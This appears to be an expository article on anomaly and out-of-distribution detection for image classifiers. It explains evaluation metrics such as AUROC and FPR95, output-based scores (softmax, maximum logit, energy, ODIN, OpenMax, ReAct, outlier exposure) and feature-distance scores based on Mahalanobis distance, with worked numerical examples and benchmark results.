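# Anomaly detection in machine learning: how systems decide what is unfamiliar and what they discard

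## What an anomaly detector does and the terms used to describe it

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that differ markedly from what a system treats as normal. Banks use it to catch stolen cards, factories to catch damaged parts, and weather networks to catch broken instruments. Machine learning developers also use it to stop a model from giving confident answers about things outside its training.

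A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. If its only classes are cat and dog, then on its own it will label a photograph of an airplane "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence. An anomaly detector is an added component meant to catch such inputs. Detectors differ a great deal in their mathematics, but they share five steps: they prepare the data, represent it as numbers, compute a score, compare the score with a threshold, and act on the result. The detector can fail to catch the airplane at any of these steps.

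### From photograph to decision

During preparation, the system resizes the photograph, rescales its pixel values and perhaps drops files that look corrupt. Dropping a file is already a judgement about what is normal. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) note in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that practitioners often regard outliers as noise or measurement error and remove them at this stage. If the airplane is removed along with the corrupt files, it never receives a score. Without rescaling, a measurement that runs from 0 to 10,000 dominates one that runs from 0 to 1 in any comparison, and an extreme value in the second can go unnoticed.

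Next the system turns the photograph into the numbers it will compare. Raw pixels work poorly when the kind of object matters. Ruff and colleagues show a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to other cats. Neural networks therefore compute features, which are numbers in an inner layer that respond to patterns in the image. Training favours features that help tell cats from dogs and does not reward a feature for wings. If no feature responds to wings, the information that best distinguishes the airplane is lost before scoring begins. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes consistent misses of this kind in detectors that rely only on familiar features.

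The same loss occurs in much simpler systems. When dust blocks a rain gauge, the gauge reports zero, which is also the most common correct reading in most places on Earth. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) explains that a range check, a fixed rule with no machine learning, therefore cannot catch the fault. A single reading does not contain the information needed to tell a blocked gauge from dry weather. Tematelewo tested methods that compare a gauge with other gauges over many days. In simulated blockages on an Oklahoma network, with limits of 5% on missed faults and on false alarms, the fastest method took 36 days on average to raise its first alarm.

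The detector then gives the input a score, a single number that is higher the more unfamiliar the input is. Many scores start from the logits, the raw numbers that the classifier's last layer computes, one per class. To get the logit for "cat", the layer multiplies each feature by a weight (how much that feature counts towards "cat") and adds up the products. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one over the known classes. These look like probabilities, say 95% cat and 5% dog, but they leave no probability for "neither", and *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls them pseudo-probabilities. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog give 95% cat, and so do logits of −3 and −6, even though the support for both classes is far weaker.

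The weights can lose information too. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of a class's weights are close to zero because the corresponding features help to recognise other classes. An unfamiliar input may produce unusual values in exactly those features, and multiplying them by near-zero weights hides them. In an example from a classifier with a thousand classes, true members of one class had an average logit of 8.959, while unknown images mistaken for that class averaged 8.143. The paper's own score, which also uses the features before weighting, averaged 0.647 for the members and 0.369 for the unknowns. The example covers only one class and the most confident mistakes, so it illustrates the mechanism but is little guide to how often it matters.

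With a score in hand, the rest of the rule is short. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering some 40 detection methods, write it as

G(x) = 1 if S(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise,

where S(x) is the score of input x, λ is the threshold, and 1 means unfamiliar. An airplane with a fairly high score still passes if λ is higher. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, took ODIN, a detector based on softmax values, and fixed one threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. They then ran it on three collections of unfamiliar ones. It missed 4% of the first collection, 11% of the second and 51% of the third, which consisted of photographed house numbers.

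### What the system does with the airplane

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest using the score to make a decision, which has at least five possible outcomes. The system can accept the input and process it as usual, or flag it, processing it with a warning attached. It can abstain, giving no answer and perhaps passing the case to a person. It can also replace the input with an estimate or discard it.

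Abstaining has the longest literature, going back to 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for it. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot reliably tell which answer is right, as with a photograph that could show either a cat or a dog. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike anything in the training data, as with a photograph of an airplane given to a model trained only on cats and dogs. Both produce the same empty answer, so readers of the output can't tell which occurred unless the system also logs the reason. In one common design, the detector screens inputs first and the classifier receives only those it accepts.

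Replacement is routine in weather records. Tematelewo notes that people who compile long climate series often want to impute missing values, or fill each gap with an estimate, to get a clean record. If they do this after a detector discards a reading, a plausible number replaces the odd one.

These actions differ in what they leave behind. Flagging keeps the input and records the doubt about it, while abstaining leaves a visible gap. Replacing or discarding an input leaves no trace of the original unless the system is designed to store it. Accepting the input leaves a record, but one that wrongly labels the airplane as a cat. The difference matters because, as Ruff and colleagues observe, an anomaly may be a worthless measurement error or the most informative case in the data, such as a cancer patient who survives for a very long time.

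### Anomalies, outliers, novelties and open sets

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, quote a 1969 definition of anomalies as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the others. They object that this leaves open how to measure deviation and how much of it counts as marked. In a detector, the features and score determine how deviation is measured, and the threshold sets how much counts as marked.

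*Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023), a survey of surveys, found that reviews still differ on how to distinguish outliers, anomalies and novelties. Ruff and colleagues explain the distinction most clearly, using a model of cats. A dog is an anomaly because it comes from a different source. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an outlier because it comes from the right source but is improbable. A newly created breed is a novelty because the source itself has changed. They then drop the distinction because essentially the same methods detect all three, and use "anomaly" in a broad sense to cover them all.

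The names of the research tasks carry more practical difference. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, sort them as follows:

- Outlier detection starts with the whole dataset in hand and looks for the members that differ from the majority, often in order to clean the data.
- Anomaly detection, in the narrow sense, learns what is normal and then judges new inputs. It treats everything normal as one group and may look for a flaw in a familiar object as well as for the wrong kind of object.
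- Novelty detection looks for new kinds of object and values them as material to learn from.
- Open-set recognition must pick out unknown classes and also name the known ones correctly.
- Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection looks for inputs from a different source than the training data, while leaving the classifier's accuracy on in-distribution (ID) inputs intact.

Open-set recognition and OOD detection are nearly the same problem, studied with different conventions. Open-set researchers usually hold back some classes of a single dataset as the unknowns, while OOD researchers take them from other datasets and are more willing to train on examples of outliers. Salehi and colleagues add that work on anomaly detection allows for unlabeled anomalies in the training data, whereas the other fields assume the data is clean.

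Defining OOD as "different from the training data" works less well for newer models. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, learned from such a broad collection of pictures that the airplane no longer counts as different. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, therefore define an OOD input for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user names. If the user typed only "cat" and "dog", the airplane is OOD. The survey found no open-set papers using such models at the leading venues up to June 2024, and concluded that OOD detection had absorbed open-set recognition. Work on ordinary classifiers, such as *COSTARR*, still uses the term "open-set".

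### A rare dog, a blurred cat and a wolf

The definitions agree about the airplane but can disagree about a photograph of a very rare dog breed. The class list includes "dog", so the photograph is ID by the usual convention. Ruff and colleagues formally define an anomaly as any input whose probability density under the distribution of normal data is at or below some threshold, and a rare breed can easily fall there. Zhang and colleagues call a source OOD only if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID source has practically none. Rare dogs have a little probability under the ID source, so they are not OOD by this definition. If the dog falls below Ruff's threshold, a detector that flags it is correct by Ruff's definition but mistaken by Zhang's.

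The blurred cat shows covariate shift, in which the class is known but its appearance has changed. In semantic shift, the class was absent from training. *COOkeD* (2025) states the common rule that only semantic shift makes an input OOD, since a classifier should still recognize a blurred cat. Detectors do not reliably follow this rule. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that leading methods rely heavily on changes in appearance, so they can easily reject known classes that merely look different. The rule also does not suit every purpose. Factory inspection systems need to detect a scratch on a familiar part, and Yang and colleagues accept that a medical classifier may be right to reject any image that differs from its training data.

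A wolf introduces semantic shift with hardly any change in appearance. Researchers call such inputs near OOD and inputs like the airplane far OOD, but they use different criteria to separate the two. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) uses similarity of meaning, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses the degree of covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues use image content for their small datasets. For ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes, they found content too ambiguous and grouped the test sets by how badly detectors did on them, so near OOD is harder on that benchmark by definition.

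### Counting the mistakes

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when it treats a normal input as anomalous, and a miss occurs when it treats an anomalous input as normal. The invented scores below are for 20 photographs of cats and dogs and five of other things.

| Anomaly score | Cats and dogs (ID) | Other things (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | – |
| 0.2 | 5 | – |
| 0.3 | – | wolf |
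| 0.5 | 2 | fox |
| 0.8 | 1 (blurred cat) | – |
| 0.9 | – | airplane, bus, house number |

With the threshold at 0.6, the detector accepts 19 of the 20 cats and dogs, or 95%, and its one false alarm is the blurred cat. It also accepts the wolf and the fox, so it misses two of the five OOD inputs. FPR95, where lower is better, is the share of OOD inputs missed when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so here it is 40%.

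AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random ID input, with ties counting half, as *In or Out?* (2023) specifies. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives 100 pairs of one OOD input and one ID input. The airplane, bus and house number score higher in all 60 of their pairs, and the wolf scores higher in 17 of 20. The fox scores higher in 17 and ties in two, which counts as 18. The AUROC is therefore 0.95. Despite this high value, the detector let through two of the five OOD inputs, which is a good reason to look at both numbers.

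AUROC scores also show that "near" and "far" predict difficulty only loosely when the grouping is based on image content. Zhang and colleagues report that a basic detector, which uses only the highest softmax value, scored 0.88 on near OOD and 0.91 on far OOD with a ten-class dataset. Far OOD is expected to be easier, but with a hundred-class dataset the detector scored higher on near OOD (0.80) than on far OOD (0.78).

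FPR95 holds a trap for anyone comparing papers. The letters stand for "false positive rate", and researchers disagree about which class is the positive one. The definition above counts ID inputs as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) sets out the alternative, in which OOD inputs are positive and the figure gives the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged once the detector has caught 95% of the OOD ones. In the table, that means lowering the threshold to 0.25 to catch the wolf, at the price of three false alarms among 20. The same detector with the same scores now has an FPR95 of 15% instead of 40%. (AUROC comes out the same either way, provided the direction of the score flips along with the labels.)

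Some researchers have used both conventions. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive in their survey, while *OpenOOD v1.5*, which shares three authors with the survey, treats OOD inputs as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive, so the split persists. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also found papers that never state which class they treat as positive, which makes the FPR95 figures in those papers nearly unusable for comparison.

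## Scores taken from a classifier's outputs

The anomaly scores that require the least computation reuse numbers a classifier already produces when choosing a label. They need no second model and often no retraining, and researchers still use them as baselines for new methods. They differ mainly in how much of the classifier's output they use.

### What softmax discards

Suppose a classifier knows K classes and computes the logit f_k(x) for class k on input x. Softmax then gives that class the probability

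p_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))].

The denominator is the sum of all K numerators, so the probabilities of the known classes always add up to 1, and none is left for "none of these". If the probability of "dog" falls, the probability of some other known class must rise, even when the photograph shows an airplane and "airplane" is not a known class.

A classifier might give one image logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and rabbit. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A second image with much stronger evidence for all three animals might get logits of 7, 6 and 5. Adding 5 to each logit multiplies every exponential, and therefore their sum, by exp(5), or about 148. This factor cancels in the division, so the second image gets the same probabilities.

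### Maximum softmax probability

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the largest softmax probability to detect unfamiliar inputs. If we reverse the sign so that a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, both images above score −0.67. Salehi and colleagues credit the paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing that a detector does not need a model of how probable each input is.

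A classifier's top probability is a poor estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, but it can still be used to rank inputs by how familiar they are. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually received even higher probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high values on noise to the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability and so makes an even split rare. A classifier with a hundred classes gave noise an average top probability of 77%, although a sensible estimate would have spread the probability across many classes.

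The ranking gets worse the more the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, reached an AUROC of 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

The same score, the classifier's top probability, also helps detect mistakes on familiar inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it separated correct from incorrect labels with an AUROC of 0.93. A low top probability therefore cannot show whether an input is ambiguous or novel, the two reasons for abstaining that Hendrickx and colleagues separate.

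### Maximum logit and energy

One way to keep the level of evidence is to skip softmax. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) uses the negative of the largest logit as the score, so the two example images get −2 and −7, and the second counts as much more familiar. The paper recommends this score for classifiers with many classes, because the number of classes does not affect a raw logit. Suppose a classifier knows four nearly identical dog breeds and a clear photograph produces a logit of 10 for each. Softmax gives each breed at most 0.25, which makes an ordinary dog look unfamiliar, while the maximum logit stays at 10.

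Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, combine all the logits into a single number called the energy:

E(x) = −log[exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))].

An input's energy is the negative log of the sum of the exponentials of its logits, and higher energy means the input is more unfamiliar. (The general form divides the logits by a constant and multiplies the log by the same constant, which is 1 here.) Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −log(11.11), or −2.41, and logits of 7, 6 and 5 give −7.41. The energies differ by 5, as the logits do, whereas softmax gives both sets the same probabilities.

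The logarithm of the largest softmax probability equals the largest logit plus the energy. In the example, that gives 2 − 2.41 = −0.41 for the first image and 7 − 7.41 = −0.41 for the second. Familiar images tend to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so softmax loses much of the signal in each by adding them. Liu and colleagues showed one network a CIFAR-10 photograph and a photograph of a house number. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

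The negated energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, where K is the number of classes, so the two scores should often rank inputs in much the same order. This bound is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand.

In early tests with a CIFAR-10 classifier and six unfamiliar datasets, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% by replacing maximum softmax probability with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets. Much of the improvement was therefore near the threshold at which FPR95 is measured.

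*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* also argues that energy has a theoretical advantage, because training lowers the energy of the training examples and so ties energy to how probable an input is. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same constant to every logit of an image changes its energy without changing the loss. Training directly rewards the gaps between logits, not their overall level, which is often informative in practice but isn't guaranteed to be.

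*TriScore* (2026) identifies a related flaw: raw energy mixes real signs of unfamiliarity with the classifier's bias towards some classes, which receive systematically larger logits on familiar data whatever the evidence in a particular image. The paper proposes subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

### ODIN's temperature and pixel shift

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a detector that keeps softmax but changes its inputs. ODIN divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature and often set to 1,000, before applying softmax. It then calculates how each pixel affects the largest probability and shifts every pixel by a tiny fixed amount in the direction that raises it. Finally, it runs the altered image through the network with the same temperature and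 uses the largest probability as its score.

Dividing the logits by 1,000 makes all the probabilities nearly equal. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 now give a top probability of 0.3337, barely above one third. More importantly, the ranking of images can change, because at a temperature of 1 the closest rival class has the most influence on the score, while at a high temperature the score depends on the average gap between the top logit and all the others.

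A classifier of dogs, cats and trucks might give a dog photograph logits of 5, 4 and −6, and an unfamiliar image logits of 5, 2 and 2. Ordinary softmax gives them top probabilities of 0.73 and 0.91, so the dog looks less familiar. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000 changes these values to 0.3347 and 0.3340, so the unfamiliar image correctly scores lower. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in real outputs, where a dog's top logit was close to the one for "cat" and far from the one for "truck", while the lower logits of an unfamiliar image were close together. Temperature does not recover the overall level of evidence, however, since logits of 7, 6 and 5 are higher on average but give a top probability of only 0.3337.

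Small changes in the pixels tend to affect the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, so the same pixel shift raises that probability more for familiar images.

In an early test on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% against crops from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the size of the shift on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection they tested. Nobody can do that for unknowns that have yet to appear, though Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images seemed not to matter. When the unknowns were 20 classes held back from the training collection, ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

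### High confidence far from the training data

A deeper problem is that softmax scores can be high even for inputs far from the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem concerns networks built with ReLU, a very common function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

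The proof follows one input as it moves away from the data:

1. Take almost any input and multiply all its numbers by a factor α, then let α grow.
2. The regions are finite in number and have no dents, so the growing input eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. Inside that region the logit of class k is α·s_k + a_k, where s_k and a_k are fixed numbers.
4. The class with the largest s_k pulls ahead of every other class by a gap that grows in proportion to α.
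5. Softmax depends on these gaps, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

The theorem covers networks with the usual fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. It requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, and the authors consider such a coincidence hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

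Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by ever larger factors until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range. Across four ordinary classifiers, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received confidence above 95%.

Dividing the logits by a temperature doesn't prevent this, because a gap that grows without limit eventually outgrows any fixed divisor. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on a classifier's outputs can identify these inputs, but their proof doesn't establish this for the maximum logit and energy scores. If the largest s_k is positive, the top logit grows without limit and both scores wrongly indicate that the input is increasingly familiar. If every s_k is negative, all the logits fall and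 both scores correctly indicate that the input is increasingly unfamiliar, even though the softmax probability still approaches 1.

By contrast, radial basis function networks, whose outputs fade with distance from the training examples, provably approach an even split between classes far from the data. For ReLU networks, the same paper proposes training on noise images, including versions altered to provoke high confidence, and penalising the network for being confident about them. This raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3, so overconfidence became harder to reach but did not disappear. The training also improved the detection of real photographs from other collections in most tests, sometimes by a wide margin. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981. There was little gain for collections that look more like the training data.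 Against CIFAR-100, a sister collection with a hundred other classes, the AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.852.

### Training with examples of the unfamiliar

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real images instead of noise. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the classifier's training loss:

loss = average of −log p_y(x) over familiar examples + λ × average of −(1/K)[log p_1(x′) + … + log p_K(x′)] over outliers.

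Here y is the correct class of a familiar image x, x′ is an outlier, and λ sets the weight of the second term (0.5 in the image experiments). The first term is the ordinary loss, which falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability for the outlier evenly over the known classes. With three classes, its minimum is 1.10. It rises to 1.41 for probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and to 3.08 for a confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. After this training, the detector can still use maximum softmax probability.

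The outliers for CIFAR-10 came from a huge collection of web images that excluded the CIFAR photographs. The average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.731 to 0.879 for CIFAR-100. Some of the learning carried over to quite different images, as when a house-number classifier exposed to natural images became better at flagging emojis.

The choice of outliers matters greatly. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to familiar images, the classifier memorised the noise and was no better at detecting new unknowns. Variety helped more than quantity, and many of their experiments used only about 1% of the web collection.

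Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy. Their loss penalises the network when the energy of a familiar image rises above one limit or the energy of an outlier falls below another. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution is equivalent to a two-way classifier that separates the training data from the chosen outliers. An input then counts as unfamiliar if it is more like these outliers than like the training data, but this does not determine how an input that resembles neither will be classified.

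A more direct approach is to give the outliers their own class, "none of these". *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) calls this a background class, which represents unknown samples during training. Softmax can then assign probability outside the known classes, and the overall level of the known classes' logits matters again. Suppose the new class has a logit of 4. It receives 83% of the probability when the known classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0, but only 3% when they have logits of 7, 6 and 5.

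Examples for training a reject class are hard to find. Bendale and Boult (2015) note in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that developers can train on uninteresting things they know about but cannot collect examples of every unknown. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a reject class and found it less competitive than their own method, which used an ordinary set of classes, even when they trained both on outliers.

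### OpenMax and ReAct

Bendale and Boult developed OpenMax to add an "unknown" class without training on any unknowns. The method works on a finished classifier:

1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the classifier labelled correctly. The average for "hammerhead shark" is high for hammerheads, fairly high for other sharks and low for baseballs.
2. Measure how far those training images lie from their class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (20 per class in the main experiments).
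3. For a new image, measure the distance to the averages of its highest-scoring classes, usually ten, and use the curves to judge how extreme each distance is.
4. Reduce those logits according to how extreme the distances are, with the most weight on the top class, and add the amounts removed to a new logit for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all K + 1 logits, and reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is too low.

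In an invented example, a classifier gives an image logits of 7, 6 and 5, a pattern that fits the first two classes badly. OpenMax removes 60% of the first logit and 40% of the second, leaving 2.8 and 3.6, and assigns the 6.6 it removed to "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is now 0.78, so the system rejects the image.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from unknown classes, and 15,000 synthetic patterns designed to trigger confident labels. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than a threshold on softmax, about 4% of the total. They expected it to struggle with close relatives of known classes, since an unknown kind of shark produces nearly the same pattern of logits as a known one.

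*ReAct* (2021) limits the features from which the last layer computes the logits. It sets a cap, such as the 90th percentile of feature values on familiar data, and reduces every larger value to that cap. The network then computes its logits from the capped features, and energy or any other output score is calculated from those logits as usual. This is meant to reduce the extreme values that can inflate the logits of unfamiliar inputs, while leaving the features of familiar inputs mostly unchanged.

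### How the scores rank

The early results are hard to compare because each paper chose its own networks, unfamiliar images and tuning procedure. Zhang and colleagues ran all of these methods under common rules in the October 2024 version of their benchmark, and tuned the methods' settings on images whose classes do not appear in the tests. The table gives AUROC on near and far OOD images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
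|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| OpenMax | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | – | – |

Maximum logit and energy perform almost identically, as their formulas suggest. With ImageNet's thousand classes, both clearly beat maximum softmax probability, the 2016 baseline, on far OOD, but their advantage almost disappears on near OOD. On CIFAR-10, the baseline matches or slightly beats them on near OOD. ODIN, which looked strong in 2017, does worse than the baseline on three of the four tests. The older test images may partly explain this change. Zhang and colleagues left out the resized collections that Liang and colleagues had used,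 because visible artefacts made them too easy to detect.

ReAct leads on ImageNet with a convolutional network but performs significantly worse with vision transformers, a newer design. Outlier exposure leads on CIFAR-10 by a wide margin. Zhang and colleagues caution that training on outliers helps mainly when the test images resemble those outliers, as the images in one near-OOD collection did here. They did not test outlier exposure on ImageNet, where outliers that do not overlap with the test images are hard to find.

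More recent papers refine the same scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) calls maximum logit the simplest and most powerful method, although ReAct beats it on both ImageNet tests in the table. The paper found that combining maximum logit with several other high logits, chosen separately for each model, cut FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73%. *TriScore* (October 2026) still rates energy above maximum softmax probability in many large-scale settings, but combines its corrected energy with other signals.

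## Scores taken from distances between internal features

The softmax, maximum logit and energy scores are all computed from the logits. Another family of scores uses the features from which the last layer computes the logits. These scores measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data.

### What the logits leave out

Rabinowitz and colleagues pointed out that near-zero weights in the last layer can hide unusual feature values. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives no weight to its third feature, which responds to wings. Photographs with features (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 9) get identical logits, but they can differ in their distance from the training features, because no training image had a wing value near 9.

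*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) states that any feature vector splits into a part that affects the logits and a part that the last layer's weights cancel to zero, so changing the cancelled part leaves every logit unchanged. It cites earlier work that used this to make images that were unlike anything in the training data but still received high confidence. The argument is strongest for networks with more features than classes. Some vision transformers have fewer features than ImageNet has classes, so their logits can retain all the information in the features, and information is lost only when a score reduces the logits to a single number.

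Softmax confidence can be very high far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues proved, but the distance to the training features is large there. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore call the softmax outputs "label-overfitted" and measure distances instead.

### Mahalanobis distance

Their method works on a finished classifier:

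1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Average the features of each class k to get the class mean μ_k.
3. Subtract from each image's features the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. The matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and how pairs of features vary together.
4. For a new input with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean: MD_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k).
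5. Use the smallest of these distances as the anomaly score.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, scales each difference by the usual amount of variation. If a class has mean (0, 0) and two features that vary independently, with variances of 9 and 1, the point (6, 0) has a squared distance of 36/9 = 4 and the point (0, 4) has a squared distance of 16/1 = 16. The point (0, 4) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance but more unusual, because values that far from the mean are rare for the second feature. If another class has mean (0, 6), the squared distance from (0, 4) to that mean is 4/1 = 4, so the point's score falls from 16 to 4.

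When two features usually rise together, the matrix also gives a large distance to an input in which one is high and the other low, even if each value is ordinary on its own.

The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, with the same shape and size for every class. Lee and colleagues point out that such distributions lead mathematically to a softmax classifier. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, since a softmax classifier can also work well on features with other distributions. They also supported the assumption by labelling test images by the nearest class mean, which matched the accuracy of softmax.

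Their early results depended heavily on two additions. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and house numbers as the unknowns, the plain distance had an FPR95 of 45.5%, better than maximum softmax probability (67.5%) but far behind ODIN (13.5%). Adding a small pixel shift like ODIN's lowered the distance's FPR95 to 7.7%, and using a weighted sum of distances from several layers lowered it further to 3.6%. Combining layers worked poorly on larger problems. Wang and colleagues found that including earlier layers of an ImageNet classifier cut the average AUROC to 0.56, well below maximum softmax probability, and researchers now mostly use only the last layer of features.

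### When the clouds have the wrong shape

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested both assumptions. It began by comparing two vision transformers trained on ImageNet: SwinV2, which labels 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, and an ordinary vision transformer, ViT, which labels 84.5%. On NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar images that its makers checked for stray ImageNet objects, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2 and 31.3% with ViT, even though SwinV2 is more accurate.

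SwinV2's features had many more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would. The spread of individual classes also differed from the shared estimate much more than in ViT (a deviation score of 0.26 against 0.05). As a result, the anomaly score depended on the magnitude (overall size) of the feature vector, and inputs with small feature vectors got low scores whatever they showed.

Plain black or single-colour images often produce short feature vectors, so a detector can classify them as familiar. The SwinV2 detector missed at least 10% of the examples in ten of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image. Scaling all feature vectors to unit length before computing the distance removed these failures.

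### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance can also fail to separate near-OOD inputs from the known classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unknowns. They split the distance into contributions from each independent direction in feature space. The unknowns stood out in the 120 directions where the features varied most. They looked like the known classes in all the other directions, which still added enough to the total distance to obscure the difference.

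Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance:

RMD_k(z) = MD_k(z) − MD_0(z).

MD_0 is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without regard to class labels. The score is again the smallest value over the classes.

In an invented example, two equally common classes have means of 5 and −5 on one feature, with a variance of 1 within each class, and do not differ on any other feature. A known input has a value of 5 on the first feature, and random variation in its other features adds 14 to its distance. An unknown input has a value of 2, which adds 9, and its other features add 5. Both have a Mahalanobis distance of 14. In the pooled data the first feature has a variance of 26, so the background distances are 25/26 + 14 = 14.96 for the known input and 4/26 + 5 = 5.15 for the unknown one. Subtracting these from 14 gives relative distances of −0.96 and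 8.85.

The subtraction removes everything the classes have in common, so the method can miss an input that is strange only in those shared features. Such an input is far from its nearest class, but its background distance is equally large, so the two cancel. The method therefore relies on unfamiliarity showing up in the directions that distinguish the known classes from each other.

Relative distance raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.749 to 0.810. With a pretrained language model and requests outside the known types, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920. The advantage mostly disappeared when Ren and colleagues trained the pretrained models further on the known classes, a step called fine-tuning. On the same requests, plain distance then scored 0.979 and relative distance 0.976. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes most of the features that do not help distinguish the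 classes.

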